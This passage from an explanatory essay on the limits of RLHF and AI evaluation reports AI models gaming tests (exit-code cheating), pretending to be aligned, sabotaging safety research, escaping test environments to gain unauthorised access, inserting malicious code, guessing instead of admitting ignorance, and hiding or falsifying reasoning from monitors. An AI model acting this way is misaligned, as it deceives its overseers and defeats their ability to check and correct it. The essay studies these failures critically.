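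A model can look robust when each request is tried only once, yet fail often when attackers retry. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, a test with one attempt per request will show about 99% resistance. With 100 attempts per request, the attacker will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests. Companies also put filters around their models, so testing the product can be a poor measure of what the model's own training achieved.

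The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it expects to be tested. Reinforcement learning may make this worse if it teaches models to seek their grader's approval.

### From chat to agents

Most preference data comes from conversations, where a person can read the model's output before acting on it. An agent runs programs and changes files, and it may finish before anyone checks what it did. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, from November 2025, tested whether good behaviour carries over from conversations to agent tasks.

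Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. One way to cheat was to make a program exit early with the code that signals success, so that every test appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own project, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage their work on detecting such cheating.

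Anthropic then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well on tests that resembled chat but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, which requires finding the loopholes. The second was to make the RLHF safety training more varied. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but the other misaligned behaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that pretrained models associate cheating with bad intentions, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions also learns other misaligned behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

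Of these remedies, permitting the cheating takes only a line of text, but the model still cheats. More varied safety training probably makes feedback more expensive, because judging whether an agent behaved well over hundreds of steps is closer to the half-hour expert comparison at $50 than to the five-minute one at $1.67. The experiment made cheating more likely than usual by giving the model methods for cheating and choosing tasks vulnerable to them. It shows that chat-based RLHF can leave agentic misalignment in place, but not how often this happens in released models.

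In 2026 several agents misbehaved outside deliberate experiments of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

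A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nineteen actions without the number of tests, and a difference between two models means little if one was tested more. Cybersecurity tests also ask models to break into systems, so some of these actions may have been the assigned task carried too far. The reports do not separate the effects of preference training from those of reinforcement learning on tasks, but they do show that the models' training was not enough to keep them within their limits. In another article in Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

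### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Admitting ignorance is a more ordinary kind of honesty, and OpenAI's models of November 2026 often fail at it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

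The rate covers only questions the model fails to answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. A model that answers only 40 correctly but guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives six wrong answers. The first model is more useful if the user can check its answers; otherwise the second is. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

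These figures do not show whether the guessing comes from preference data, other rewards or something else. Raters who prefer confident answers would raise the rate of guessing, while instructions to reward admissions of uncertainty, like those OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers, would lower it.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, and not a measurement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with", an area in which a small amount of RLHF had improved a far weaker model in 2022.

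### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

The models that are hardest to control may be ones that haven't been released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

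Mills gives two technical reasons for the concern. First, reinforcement learning makes models more capable, and more capable models are better at gaming their rewards and may bypass safeguards if doing so raises their score. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, human feedback on that reasoning could reward convincing but misleading explanations, much as feedback on answers rewarded convincing errors in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

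The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how widespread the doubts are or how often the models misbehave. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", since its own staff would still be using it.
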